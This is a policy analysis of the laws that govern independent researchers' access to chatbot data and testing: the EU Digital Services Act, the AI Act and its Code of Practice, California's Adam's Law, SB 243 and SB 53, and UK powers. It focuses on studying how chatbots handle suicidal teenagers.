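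Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reproduces the text of the article. To become a vetted researcher, an applicant must:

- belong to a research organisation
- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose who funds the research
- show that they can keep the data secure and protect personal information
- show that the research needs this data, for this length of time
- use the data only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, or the measures a company takes against them
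- commit to publishing the results free of charge.

Vetted researcher status covers only one research project. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a set of answers for applicants, explains that a civil society group can count as a research organisation if it does scientific research in support of a public-interest mission, but a freelance journalist can't. Disclosing a commercial tie isn't enough, because applicants must also be independent of commercial interests.

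Systemic risks include illegal content and threats to elections. They also include harm to minors and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A study of how a chatbot responds to suicidal teenagers clearly concerns both of these harms.

The rest of the procedure comes from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), detailed rules usually called the delegated act. Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025) reported that the act took effect on 29 October 2025. Applicants must describe the data they want, including its format and scope, and justify their need for it. They must also identify privacy and security risks, explain how they will limit them, and state what they will do with the data.

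Applicants therefore have to describe data they have never seen. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, points out that researchers lack inside knowledge of what platforms collect. The delegated act partly addresses this by requiring each company, now including OpenAI, to publish a catalogue of its data. The catalogue needn't be complete, and researchers can request data it doesn't list.

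The coordinator then has 80 working days to send the company a "reasoned request" or tell the applicants why it won't. It can take longer in justified cases if it gives a new date. It also decides how the researchers get the data, for example by file transfer or in a secure facility. The company has to supply the documentation needed to understand the data, including change logs, and can't add its own restrictions on how researchers store or analyse the data.

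A company that objects has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue only that it doesn't have access to the data, or that sharing the data would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. Either way, it must propose an alternative. The coordinator rules within another 15 days. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations aren't an automatic reason to refuse, though they may justify a more secure method of access.

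The coordinator considers users' privacy when vetting the application, and privacy isn't one of the grounds on which a company can object to a request. The delegated act treats an approved request as a legal obligation under EU data protection law, so a company can't claim that it has no lawful basis for sharing the data the coordinator has ordered it to share.

If the company loses, it can ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator may decline, and if the talks fail, the coordinator's decision stands. The company can also go to court at any point. The law firm Matheson's guide to the process, *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, notes that a company in Ireland would use the appeal routes in Irish broadcasting law, which have tight time limits.

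Approved researchers have little flexibility. According to Coimisiún na Meán, they must apply again to add a colleague, extend their access or reuse the data in another project. A team comparing two platforms has to submit two applications. Researchers also can't show the data to peer reviewers, so a journal would have to judge a finding about ChatGPT without seeing the data.

### The right to publicly accessible data

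Article 40(12) creates a separate right to data that is "publicly accessible" in a service's online interface. On a social network, this includes public posts and their like counts. Researchers apply directly to the company and don't need to belong to a research organisation, but they must still meet the conditions on commercial independence, funding, data security and necessity. The company must give access without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible.

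This route should be quicker because it involves no regulator, but it leaves the first decision to the company under study. A coordinator can't make the request on a researcher's behalf. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells researchers to consider whether public data would be enough before they apply for other data.

### How ChatGPT became a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA). ChatGPT, along with Reddit and Roblox, has until January 2027 to comply with the act's strictest duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function (PPC Land, 2026) for the six months to March 2026 (The Next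 Web, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*), up from 120.4 million half a year earlier.

OpenAI now has to assess the systemic risks of its service, reduce them, pay for an independent audit each year and open its data to researchers. Slaughter and May, a law firm, says OpenAI must also repeat the risk assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. OpenAI will have to publish reports on the assessments and audits, so researchers will get some documents without applying. It can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach.

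These duties apply to companion apps only if they reach the same threshold. This leaves an awkward gap, because the companion apps in Brewster and colleagues' study handled teenagers' crises far worse than the general assistants did.

The label is odd because the DSA has no category for chatbots. The law defines a search engine as any service that lets people search "in principle, all websites", whatever form the results take. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT responds to prompts "including by searching the web" and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies. But much of what people do with ChatGPT involves no search, such as when a teenager types that nobody would notice if they disappeared. If OpenAI's duties stop at the search function, researchers may have no right to data about that conversation.

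Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, regard the question as open. They note that the law makes a company assess risks from its service "and its related systems", and see a case for treating the chat function as one of those systems. They also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging, which OpenAI could cite to argue that ChatGPT's designation likewise excludes chat.

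Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) go further in *Between search and platform*, arguing that ChatGPT acts as a search engine even when it answers from memory, because it was trained on much of the internet and meets the same need for information. But the legal definition is about searching websites, and a model that answers from memory doesn't search any. They also argue that ChatGPT is partly an online platform because users can build custom versions of it for other people.

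The argument from related systems seems stronger. The same product handles both kinds of message, often in a single conversation, and Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT uses search for 46% of queries. If a teenager looks up a chemistry formula and then mentions suicide, it would be hard to assess the risks without considering what came after the formula. No court has considered the point. Peers reports that Amazon, Zalando and the porn site Stripchat lost challenges to their designations in the EU's General Court, and that Amazon and Zalando have appeals pending, but none of those services is a chatbot.

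### Does a right to data include a right to run tests?

If the duties do reach the chat function, researchers could ask for records of what ChatGPT has done, but they might also want to know how it would respond to 300 simulated teenagers. Whether Article 40 covers those responses depends on the meaning of "data", which neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms exploit this omission by treating data as ready-made sets of anonymised figures. The Irish regulator reads the term far more broadly, telling applicants that "any type of data may be requested".

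The right arguably includes testing. Article 40 exists partly so that researchers can judge whether a company's safety measures work, and records alone may not show this for a chatbot. For example, if few under-18s whose accounts list their correct age mention suicide, the records will contain few examples of the teenage protections in action. The law also lets a coordinator specify an API as the means of access, and most researchers already test these models by sending prompts through an API.

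The wording of Article 40 suggests that researchers' right to data doesn't include testing a model with new prompts. Companies can object to a request on two grounds, one of which is that they don't have the data. The delegated act gives "non-existence of the requested data" as an example, and a reply to a prompt that nobody has sent doesn't exist yet. Article 40 also lets regulators demand an explanation of the "testing" of a company's algorithms, but it gives researchers no equivalent power. This suggests that lawmakers had testing in mind and chose not to extend it to researchers. A coordinator who ordered OpenAI to build a research API would therefore have a weak case if OpenAI appealed.

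Researchers have a better claim to the results of tests the company has already run. The delegated act lists the results of A/B tests, in which a company compares versions of a feature by giving them to different users, as examples of data. It also lists data on content moderation systems, including logs of changes. A chatbot's safety filters arguably count as such systems.

It is also unclear what counts as public data on ChatGPT. A post on X is the same for everyone who opens it, while ChatGPT generates each answer for one user and shows it only in that user's account. On a strict reading, the only public data would be what anyone can open, such as conversations users have shared by link. On a looser reading, the answers are public because anybody can type the question. A page of Google results doesn't exist until someone enters a query either, and the Commission has just put ChatGPT in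 the same legal category as Google Search. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that researchers have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, but this doesn't settle whether its answers count.

The looser reading would matter most for automated prompting, which companies' terms of service may forbid. The Commission fined X in December 2025 partly because X's terms barred eligible researchers from scraping (collecting public data with software). If ChatGPT's answers are public data, a ban on automated prompting seems open to the same objection. OpenAI could reply that scraping copies existing data, while each prompt makes OpenAI pay to generate a new answer.

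Even a win on this point would work much like a safe harbour. Researchers could automate their use of the ordinary app, but OpenAI wouldn't have to build anything more for them.

| What researchers might ask OpenAI for | Article | Does the right cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly counts of crisis messages shown, by age group | 40(4) | Very probably, if the duties reach the chat function |
| Results of OpenAI's own tests of its teenage protections | 40(4) | Probably |
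| A sample of real conversations, read in a secure facility | 40(4) | Probably, under strict conditions |
| Replies to the researchers' own automated prompts | 40(12) | Unsettled |
| A research API with age settings and pinned versions | 40(4) | Probably not |

The EU could remove the doubt by amending the law. Scott (2026), in *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*, reports that on 4 December 2026 the Commission gave the public six weeks to comment on how the DSA has performed and what should change. The review, which the law required by November 2027, will cover the role of outside groups in enforcement, so researchers could ask for an explicit right to test.

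### One request, from January to September

Imagine that a university team files a request about ChatGPT with the Irish regulator on Monday 11 January 2027. The team asks for three things:

- weekly counts of the conversations that OpenAI's software flags for suicidal intent, by age group
- a log of changes to that software
- a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations with users under 18, which the team would read in a secure facility.

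The regulator approves the request, and OpenAI contests it at every stage.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator sends OpenAI the request | 80 working days | 7 May |
| OpenAI asks for changes | 15 days | 24 May |
| Regulator rules on the changes | 15 days | 8 June |
| OpenAI asks for mediation | 5 working days | 15 June |
| The two sides agree on a mediator and start | 20 working days | 13 July |
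| Mediation ends | Up to 40 working days | 8 September |
| OpenAI hands over the data | A "reasonable period" set by the regulator | No fixed date |

These dates allow for weekends and Irish public holidays. If OpenAI raised no objection and the regulator gave it a month to comply, the team would have its data in early June, five months after applying. If every step were contested, eight months would pass before OpenAI's time to comply began. The regulator could save 12 weeks by declining mediation, but a court case or an extension of the first deadline could add far more.

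Some of OpenAI's objections would be plausible. It could argue that the log of changes would help people evade its filters. The regulator would have to weigh how likely and how serious that harm is, and whether a secure facility already prevents it. OpenAI might one day say it can't read the conversations, since it has announced plans to encrypt messages even from itself. The delegated act names encryption as a technical restriction that can explain why a company lacks access, so the plan could limit both this right of access and the other ways of studying real conversations.

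ChatGPT can change substantially in the eight months between an application and the end of mediation. Lorente and Gardhouse named ChatGPT 5.2 as the latest version in their article, which a journal accepted on 23 January 2026. OpenAI released the first GPT-6 models 242 days later, on 22 September, and had moved on to GPT-6.2 by November. A team that applied on the day the article was accepted, and met the same resistance, would have reached the end of mediation as GPT-6 came out. Smaller changes come faster. The OpenAI endpoint that Kirgis and colleagues tested went from mostly harmful to mostly helpful behaviour in two months.

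The delay harms some research more than other research. Counts of flagged conversations from March 2027 will still be accurate in September and, combined with the log of changes, could show whether a new filter reduced the number of missed cases. But they would be much less useful as a warning about the version teenagers are using by then. The request sets a start and an end date for access, so a team would do well to ask for a period long enough to cover several updates. Asking for an extension later means another wait of up to 80 working days.

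### What happened on social media

By the time researchers could use the new procedure, they had lost much of the access that platforms used to give voluntarily. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research API in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Results under Article 40 have since been mixed.

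| | Public data, from the company | Internal data, through a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| **Granted** | AliExpress made commitments to the Commission. A Berlin court issued a temporary order against X | No confirmed case |
| **Refused** | X, which the Commission fined | A request about political content on TikTok |
| **Delayed** | Meta and TikTok | Most of the first 49 applications, possibly including AlgorithmWatch's |

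The fine on X is the clearest success. On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined the company €120 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data and for two other breaches of the DSA, which concerned its blue "verified" badges and its archive of advertisements. It was the first fine under the law, and it showed that companies can be penalised for obstructing this access. But the fine came two years after the Commission opened the case in December 2023, and it doesn't itself give researchers the data they asked for.

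In October 2025, the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's suspicions, which the company can contest or address by offering changes. More than a year later, neither company had paid a fine. Scott puts total fines under the DSA at €870 million, and the penalties on X and two Chinese shopping sites, AliExpress and Temu, account for all of it.

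Researchers have also gone to court. In February 2025, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, access to public data about the German election later that month. The order was temporary and X contested it, but it suggests that a national court can act much faster than the Commission when a deadline is close. Peers notes that the case law hasn't clarified whether private parties can enforce the DSA, so it's unclear whether researchers can generally sue.

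The route to internal data opened only in October 2025, and researchers have used it far less than regulators had reason to expect. In a survey by the Irish regulator earlier that year, 103 researchers expected to submit 602 applications in the first 12 months. By 19 May 2026, more than halfway through that period, the European Commission had counted 49, about a twelfth of the expected total (*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). The Commission said the applications were still being assessed and described the roundtable as a way to help launch the first data requests, so it seems that no company had yet received one.

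One reason may be the work involved. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes legal, technical and organisational barriers that remained after the delegated act. The best account of these barriers in practice is *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026), which describes a refused application for TikTok data. Goanta, Iamnitchi and a colleague applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They requested public data that was hard to collect and internal data such as TikTok's guidelines for enforcing its rules.

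The Irish regulator turned the applicants down on 19 February 2026, roughly when the 80 working days ran out, because they had failed five of the seven conditions. It wanted more evidence of their commercial independence, their data security, their need for the data and their plans for publishing results without exposing anyone. They also failed to prove that they worked at their universities, because their documents weren't in an official language of the authority making the decision.

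Two members of the team had already taken part in a pilot of the procedure, and the team's security plans followed the standards that had won them research grants. They blame themselves for applying before the regulators had published guidance, and they accept that access to such sensitive data should be hard to get. They advise treating an application as a legal procedure for the whole university, with its lawyers and its data protection and security officers involved from the start. That approach favours large institutions and would be a heavy burden for a team that only wanted a weekly count of crisis messages.

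The request closest to chatbots came from AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems. In the first week of the new rules, it asked for data on Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. It wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at the summary. In the group's press release, its head of tech research, Oliver Marsh, complained that Google said it had assessed the tool's risks but left the details "mysterious".

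It is unclear whether AlgorithmWatch has obtained vetted access to investigate AI Overviews. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September 2026 that it was "already using" such access, which would be the first known success, but AlgorithmWatch's own announcements confirm only that it applied. If its application was among those still under assessment in May, it had by then waited well beyond the standard 80 working days. The request was for counts of what users did, so it doesn't test whether a coordinator would order a company to let outsiders experiment on an AI system.

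It is too early to call the vetted route a failure, since the first applicants had no guidance and no successful examples to copy. OpenAI will enter the system after regulators have had more than a year of practice. But the same Irish regulator will do most of the work, and Goanta and Iamnitchi say it has limited resources.

### The UK's research power

Britain is outside the EU and has no equivalent of Article 40 in operation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations requiring companies to provide information to independent researchers who study online safety. Companies have no duty under the act to provide it until ministers make those regulations.

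There is no sign that they have used the power. In September 2026, Boutopoulou, lead author of a report for a publicly funded taskforce on the subject, was still arguing that British researchers needed better access to social media data. She described a growing gap between the demand for independent evidence and the supply. Her example is Meta's agreement in the United States, subject to court approval, to set default time limits for teenagers and restrict teenagers' use at night. The British government expects similar protections for users in the UK, but researchers there may have no way to find out whether the protections work.

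The power probably covers only some chatbots, because it applies to companies that the Online Safety Act 2023 regulates. That act applies mainly to search services and to services on which users can see what other users have posted. It probably covers ChatGPT's search function and a companion app on which users publish characters for others to talk to, but probably not a chatbot that only talks to one person at a time and doesn't search the web. In February 2026, the government said it would make all chatbots follow the act's rules on illegal content. That wouldn't necessarily extend the research power to them, and a chatbot can badly mishandle a conversation with a suicidal teenager without producing anything illegal.

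British ministers can require companies to provide "information", but as with "data" in the DSA, it is unclear whether this includes letting researchers run new tests. The regulations would have to specify what companies must provide, so ministers could try to settle the question before anyone files a request.

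## Whom do the new AI laws let in?

AI-specific laws mostly give access to auditors and regulators. None of the laws compared here gives an independent researcher the right to test a chatbot. They differ in who gets access, what they may see or do, which harms are covered, and whether an outsider may publish the results. The laws that clearly cover a suicidal 15-year-old give access to documents or statistics, while the rules that provide for testing mainly address large-scale dangers.

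### How researchers disappeared from Adam's Law

The drafts of Adam's Law, California's new law on children and companion chatbots, would have given researchers a way to see audit findings. Legislators removed that provision 13 days before the governor signed the law on 10 September 2026.

The law covers companion apps and any other AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over time, with some exceptions such as customer service bots. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), a July analysis of the bill, explains that general-purpose products such as ChatGPT and Gemini can meet this definition.

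Audits had been contentious in California since the previous year. The state's first companion chatbot law, SB 243 of 2025, originally required outside audits, but Assembly amendments removed them, according to *Companion chatbots* (2025), a legislative summary of the bill. In early 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), that would have brought audits back and sent the reports to the state. They paused it after child safety groups and others objected to its loopholes and to the way it was proposed. The new bill, SB 1119, built on the measure's framework.

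The March 2026 version of SB 1119 required the state Attorney General to set up a process for "qualified researchers" to get anonymised, aggregated audit data. Later versions, which CalMatters (2026) publishes with the changes marked, narrowed that access over the summer.

| | 25 June | 17 August | 10 September (signed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First audit** | Within 180 days of the Attorney General's audit rules, then yearly | By July 2027, then at least every two years | By January 2029, then every two years |
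| **Full audit report** | Goes to the Attorney General | Goes to the Attorney General | Stays with the company unless the Attorney General requests it "for cause" |
| **What the public sees** | A yearly overview by the Attorney General | The report, with redactions | A high-level summary posted by the company |
| **What researchers get** | Aggregated audit data, and possibly audit reports in confidence | Aggregated audit data, and possibly specific findings in confidence | Nothing beyond what the public sees |

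The August draft described a qualified researcher in three ways:

- someone with a research affiliation or relevant professional expertise
- someone with a legitimate research purpose, in the public interest, that concerns the risks of companion chatbots to children
- someone who commits to ethical standards and can meet confidentiality and data protection requirements.

The draft required "any" of these, so on a literal reading, a promise to behave ethically would have been enough. This was probably a drafting error, and the Attorney General could have set further conditions before sharing anything from a report.

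Even this clause would not have let researchers test a chatbot themselves. They would have depended on whatever the auditors had chosen to examine. They could have learned, for example, that four of ten audited companies had never tested their crisis messages in long conversations.

It is unclear why legislators dropped the clause for researchers. In April, an industry coalition objected to sharing audit reports with private advocacy groups, and a Senate committee analysis suggested removing the sharing provision. The clause for researchers survived until the end of August. The Assembly committee's July analysis summarises the industry's objections at length, including complaints about the burden of audits, but mentions none to that clause.

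### What the auditor gets

The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), gives an auditor "all documentation reasonably necessary" to do the audit. To protect trade secrets, security or privacy, the company may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read the material on its premises.

The final amendments also redefined the audit. The August draft defined it as an audit "for compliance with this chapter", with a report on whether the company had "substantially complied". The signed law defines it as an assessment of the company's internal controls, processes and systems, with a report on whether the company has set up policies and practices to comply with the law, and followed them.

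This difference would matter for the suicidal 15-year-old. Suppose a company has a written crisis policy and has tested it on 500 single messages, and the chatbot gave a crisis line number every time. The auditor would have to describe the policy and include the records of those tests. If the chatbot stops giving the crisis line number after 90 messages in a conversation, the records wouldn't show it. The auditor could try a long conversation in the public app, but the law doesn't require the company to provide test accounts, a research API or a pinned version.

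The company then writes a summary of the audit for the Attorney General. The lead auditor certifies the audit under penalty of perjury, but the officer who vouches for the summary does so not under penalty of perjury. If the Attorney General asks for the full report, the company may redact trade secrets and personal details. The report remains confidential, but the Attorney General can use it to enforce the law.

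The law contains two versions of the audit section. Both give auditors access to documents but don't give researchers any access. One version requires auditors to be competent and independent, and forbids payment that depends on the results. The other omits these rules and applies only if AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, takes effect by 1 January 2027. The July analysis suggested aligning the audits with AB 1405 and with SB 813, another bill with an auditing scheme.

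Many companies will not need an audit for years, if ever. Those with less than $500 million in revenue in the previous year are exempt until 2032. They probably include many makers of companion apps, the group that did worst in Brewster and colleagues' study.

The audit duty also applies only to companies that allow children to use their chatbots. In 2025, Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18. If the ban stays in place, the company presumably needs no audit, however many children get past its age checks. It would only have to carry out the checks and publish a general description of them.

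### How the law changes testing from outside

Adam's Law could make it easier for outsiders to test the protections for children, though that isn't its purpose. One of the two options it gives companies is to apply most of those protections to everyone. If a company does this, a researcher could test them from an ordinary adult account.

Otherwise, they must determine users' ages, relying first on a signal from the user's device. From 2027, parents in California will be able to set up a phone or computer to send apps its user's age bracket, such as 13 to 16. App developers must treat this signal as the main evidence of age. A researcher might therefore be able to set up a phone as a 15-year-old's and get the teenage version of a chatbot without giving the chatbot company a false date of birth. The researcher would still be misstating who uses the phone, which the company's terms might forbid.

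The law's default time limits would also slow this researcher down. A child's account will allow one hour of chat per session and two hours per day. A 100-message conversation takes about 50 minutes to type, so the researcher could complete two per day. The 300 conversations needed to rule out a 1% failure rate would take 150 days on one account. A linked parent account could lift the limits, but the researcher would have to create that as well. A test environment would avoid the problem because no real child would be using it.

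The law may also discourage companies from sharing children's conversations voluntarily. It forbids them to use or share a child's personal information except where necessary to run the product, protect safety and security, comply with state or federal law, or defend legal claims. A company could argue that sharing data with researchers protects users' safety, but a cautious lawyer might advise against relying on that argument. If a state or federal law required research access, the exception for legal compliance would cover the sharing.

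Some valuable evidence may not survive. The August draft would have required companies to keep every conversation with a child for as long as the chatbot was in use, plus ten years. There were good privacy reasons to drop this requirement, since it would have created an enormous store of intimate material. The signed law requires companies to keep only records that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it, for at least three years. The duty begins when the company alerts a parent to an imminent threat, or learns that a child has died or been seriously hurt because of the conversations. If the company's software misses the danger and nobody reports the outcome, the company may delete the conversation, even though researchers would most need to study these missed cases.

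The most useful public figure may come from the older law, SB 243. From July 2027, it requires companies to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention must post data from the reports online. Anyone can analyze these figures and publish the results. But the law doesn't require a breakdown by age, and, as with OpenAI's weekly estimate, the figures depend on how well the company's detector works.

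Researchers can influence the companies' own tests a little. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must write a risk assessment that cites the public benchmarks and research it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why it ran no other tests. So if a research team publishes a good test of long conversations, companies might adopt it, or at least find it harder to justify ignoring the problem. But companies don't have to publish these assessments, so the team might never learn how the chatbots scored.

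State attorneys general had already asked for much more. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the letter asked the companies to let academics and civil society groups evaluate systems before release, without retaliation, and publish their findings "without prior approval from the company". The letter covered harm to children. It was only a request, however, and tests before release would miss failures that later updates introduce.

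### The EU's AI Act

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose AI models (those that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini). The office may do this to investigate a "systemic risk", or when a company's documents aren't enough to show whether it is complying with the law.

The Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026.

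The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the testing, including members of its scientific advisory panel. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert", which can lead to an evaluation. A university researcher on the panel might therefore get to test a model, but they would be working on the Commission's question and would have to keep what they learned from the company confidential.

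Article 92 is also not well suited to cases where a chatbot mishandles a teenager's crisis, because the article concerns the model and the failure may lie in the product layer. The Commission might argue that "further appropriate technical means" include access to that layer, at least where it affects how the model behaves.

The definition of systemic risk raises a similar difficulty. It includes serious effects on public health and fundamental rights, which could cover harm to many teenagers, but the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A chatbot's failure to show a crisis line doesn't obviously come from such capabilities, though an unusual ability to make lonely teenagers depend on it might.

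### The Code of Practice

The best terms for outside testers are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta declined.

Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test any model that may pose systemic risks before its release. The two main exceptions are when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough and when the company has looked for suitable evaluators and found none.

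The Code also covers models that are already on the market. Signatories agree to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to:

- the most capable version of the model
- the version with the fewest safeguards
- the model's written reasoning, where it exists.

The companies must publish the criteria they use to choose these evaluators. They may not train their models on the tests without permission. They also promise the evaluators they select a form of safe harbour, with no legal or technical retaliation against those who follow certain rules, such as not disrupting the service or misusing personal data.

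The Code also says that a signatory's disclosure procedure must not let it delay or block publication of findings for more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. By contrast, one of OpenAI's published contract excerpts requires testers to get the company's written approval before publishing anything.

These terms would be very valuable to someone studying consumer harms, but the Code applies them to systemic risks. Signatories must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest to the harms of companion apps, but the Code describes it as strategically influencing large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, so an evaluator could argue for studying dependence among teenagers,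 but the company would decide whether to accept that evaluator.

The access is also limited to models. The Code doesn't guarantee access to the apps built on them, which an evaluator would need in order to study the version that teenagers use.

A law could apply the Code's terms on free access, retaliation and publication to consumer products. But it would have to change who chooses the evaluators, because a company is unlikely to pick its harshest critics.

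### When only catastrophes count

California's main law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53 of 2025, shows how a safety law can miss consumer harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve specific dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. If a chatbot contributed to 100 suicides in separate conversations, those deaths would not meet the law's definition.

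SB 53 doesn't require developers to give outsiders access, even to evaluate the risk of the catastrophes it covers. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, report how far they involved outside evaluators, but they can comply by reporting that they involved none.

The table compares these rules with the August draft of Adam's Law. The DSA, by contrast, requires vetted researchers to commit to publishing their results.

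| Law or rules | Who gets access | To what | For which harms | Can outsiders publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adam's Law, as signed** | An auditor paid by the company | Documents | Harm to children, including severe emotional harm | The company posts a summary, and may bind the auditor to confidentiality |
| **Adam's Law, August draft** | Qualified researchers, through the Attorney General | Audit findings and aggregated data | Harm to children, including severe emotional harm | Yes, within the Attorney General's conditions |
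| **SB 243 (California)** | Everyone | Yearly counts of crisis referrals | Suicide and self-harm | Yes |
| **SB 53 (California)** | Nobody outside the company | Only what the company publishes | Catastrophes | Yes, but only using published reports |
| **EU AI Act, Article 92** | The European Commission and experts it appoints | The model, through an API or other means | Breaches of the rules on models, and systemic risks | No right to publish |
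| **EU Code of Practice (voluntary)** | Evaluators chosen by the company | The model, including a version with few safeguards | Systemic risks | Yes, normally after a delay of at most 30 business days |

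## Who should qualify, who should decide, and who should pay?

Even if a law gave independent researchers the right to test chatbots, a company could obstruct them by taking a year to read each application, charging more than a university can afford or insisting on approving the results. A legislature would have to ban these tactics in the law itself or give someone the power to stop them.

### The gatekeeper

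Companies currently decide, for the most part, which researchers get special access. They know their systems best and can approve requests quickly. But Harrington and Vermeulen found that this lets companies favour research that matches their priorities or threatens their business less. They cite an earlier study, which reported a "strong impression that access to OpenAI employees improves access to their programs". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which presumably lets each company decide when they are appropriate.

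In 2022, researchers at Stanford proposed a milder version in which a review board would read applications and recommend some to the company, which would make the final decision.

The DSA lets a regulator overrule a company, but a regulator that mostly deals with broadcasters and social networks may struggle to judge the quality of a chatbot study. Harrington and Vermeulen think an independent expert body might do this better. They would let it select researchers, distribute subsidised API credits and authorise access to data. They suspect that companies would not cooperate unless the law required them to.

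Britain has considered similar choices for online services in general. *Researchers’ access to information from regulated online services*, a 2025 report by Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, sets out three options. According to a summary by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, the government could clarify the existing rules, place new duties on companies and have a regulator enforce them, or give an independent intermediary the legal power to manage access.

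The last two options work well together. An expert body could decide who gets access, and a regulator could fine companies that don't comply. The main drawback is that a new body would take time to set up and would have to recruit from a small pool of experts, some of whom have worked for the companies.

### Project approval or standing accreditation

Under the DSA, researchers need approval for each project. This makes sense when they want to read real users' conversations, because whether they should have access depends on what they hope to learn. It makes much less sense for simulated conversations, because a team that tests every new version of ChatGPT can't know months ahead what it will want to test.

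Researchers with standing accreditation would pass one check and could then use low-risk tools at any time. Harrington and Vermeulen want this kind of ongoing access for monitoring. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered accreditation for auditors, with endorsements for specialities. SB 813, as California's legislature passed it in August 2026, has the state certify testing organisations.

Under another proposal, companies would give API keys to several trusted organisations. Each organisation would admit researchers from its own network and be responsible for any misuse. This would spread the work of selecting researchers, but a university that could lose its key over one careless student might admit very few students.

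A law could match the approval to the risk:

| Access | Approval | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, through a research API or test environment | Standing accreditation | A verified identity and a secure account |
| Filter scores and switches for individual safeguards | Standing accreditation plus a security check | Approved devices and restricted access within the team |
| Real conversations | Approval of each project | Ethical review and a secure facility |

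METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) shows some of what a security check could cover. METR staff need phishing-resistant logins, most services accept only preapproved devices, and researchers can view transcripts only from models they are authorised to use. OpenAI is reviewing its rules for higher-risk outside tests, including how testers isolate a model and when they must stop.

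Good rules don't prevent every mistake. In March 2026, a month after METR published its list, one of its researchers accidentally exposed an API key while running AI agents on a personal cloud server. According to The Stack's *How a vibe coded app let hackers use 600k worth of AI*, hackers used $600,000 worth of credits before anyone caught them. METR hadn't noticed because its access was free. An accreditation body should therefore require spending alerts even when access is free.

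### Who counts as a researcher?

The simplest rule is to admit only people at universities and research institutes. These organisations usually have ethics boards and data protection officers, and they can lose their access if a staff member breaks the rules. But Harrington and Vermeulen warn that this may exclude groups that combine research with advocacy, as many that study AI's effects on society do. The Knight-Georgetown Institute has argued that journalists and civil society organisations need access to platform data too.

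The case for giving journalists access is stronger for running tests than for reading user data. A journalist who tests a chatbot with 300 simulated teenagers doesn't see anyone's private messages, so there seems to be little reason to require a university post. Journalists who want to read real conversations could work with an institution that accepts legal responsibility for protecting the conversations.

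A similar question is whether foreign researchers should qualify. The EU reserves at least 80% of the places on its scientific panel for AI for people from the EU and a few neighbouring countries, with at most three from any one country. Such a quota would be a poor rule for testing products used worldwide, though it may suit a panel that advises EU officials. OpenAI has acknowledged that the outside testers of GPT-4 were skewed towards English-speaking academics in the US, Canada and the UK. Such a group could easily miss that a chatbot handles a crisis well in English but badly in Hindi. A regulator would find it harder to punish a researcher abroad for a leak, which is another reason to require a local partner for research on real conversations but not on simulated ones.

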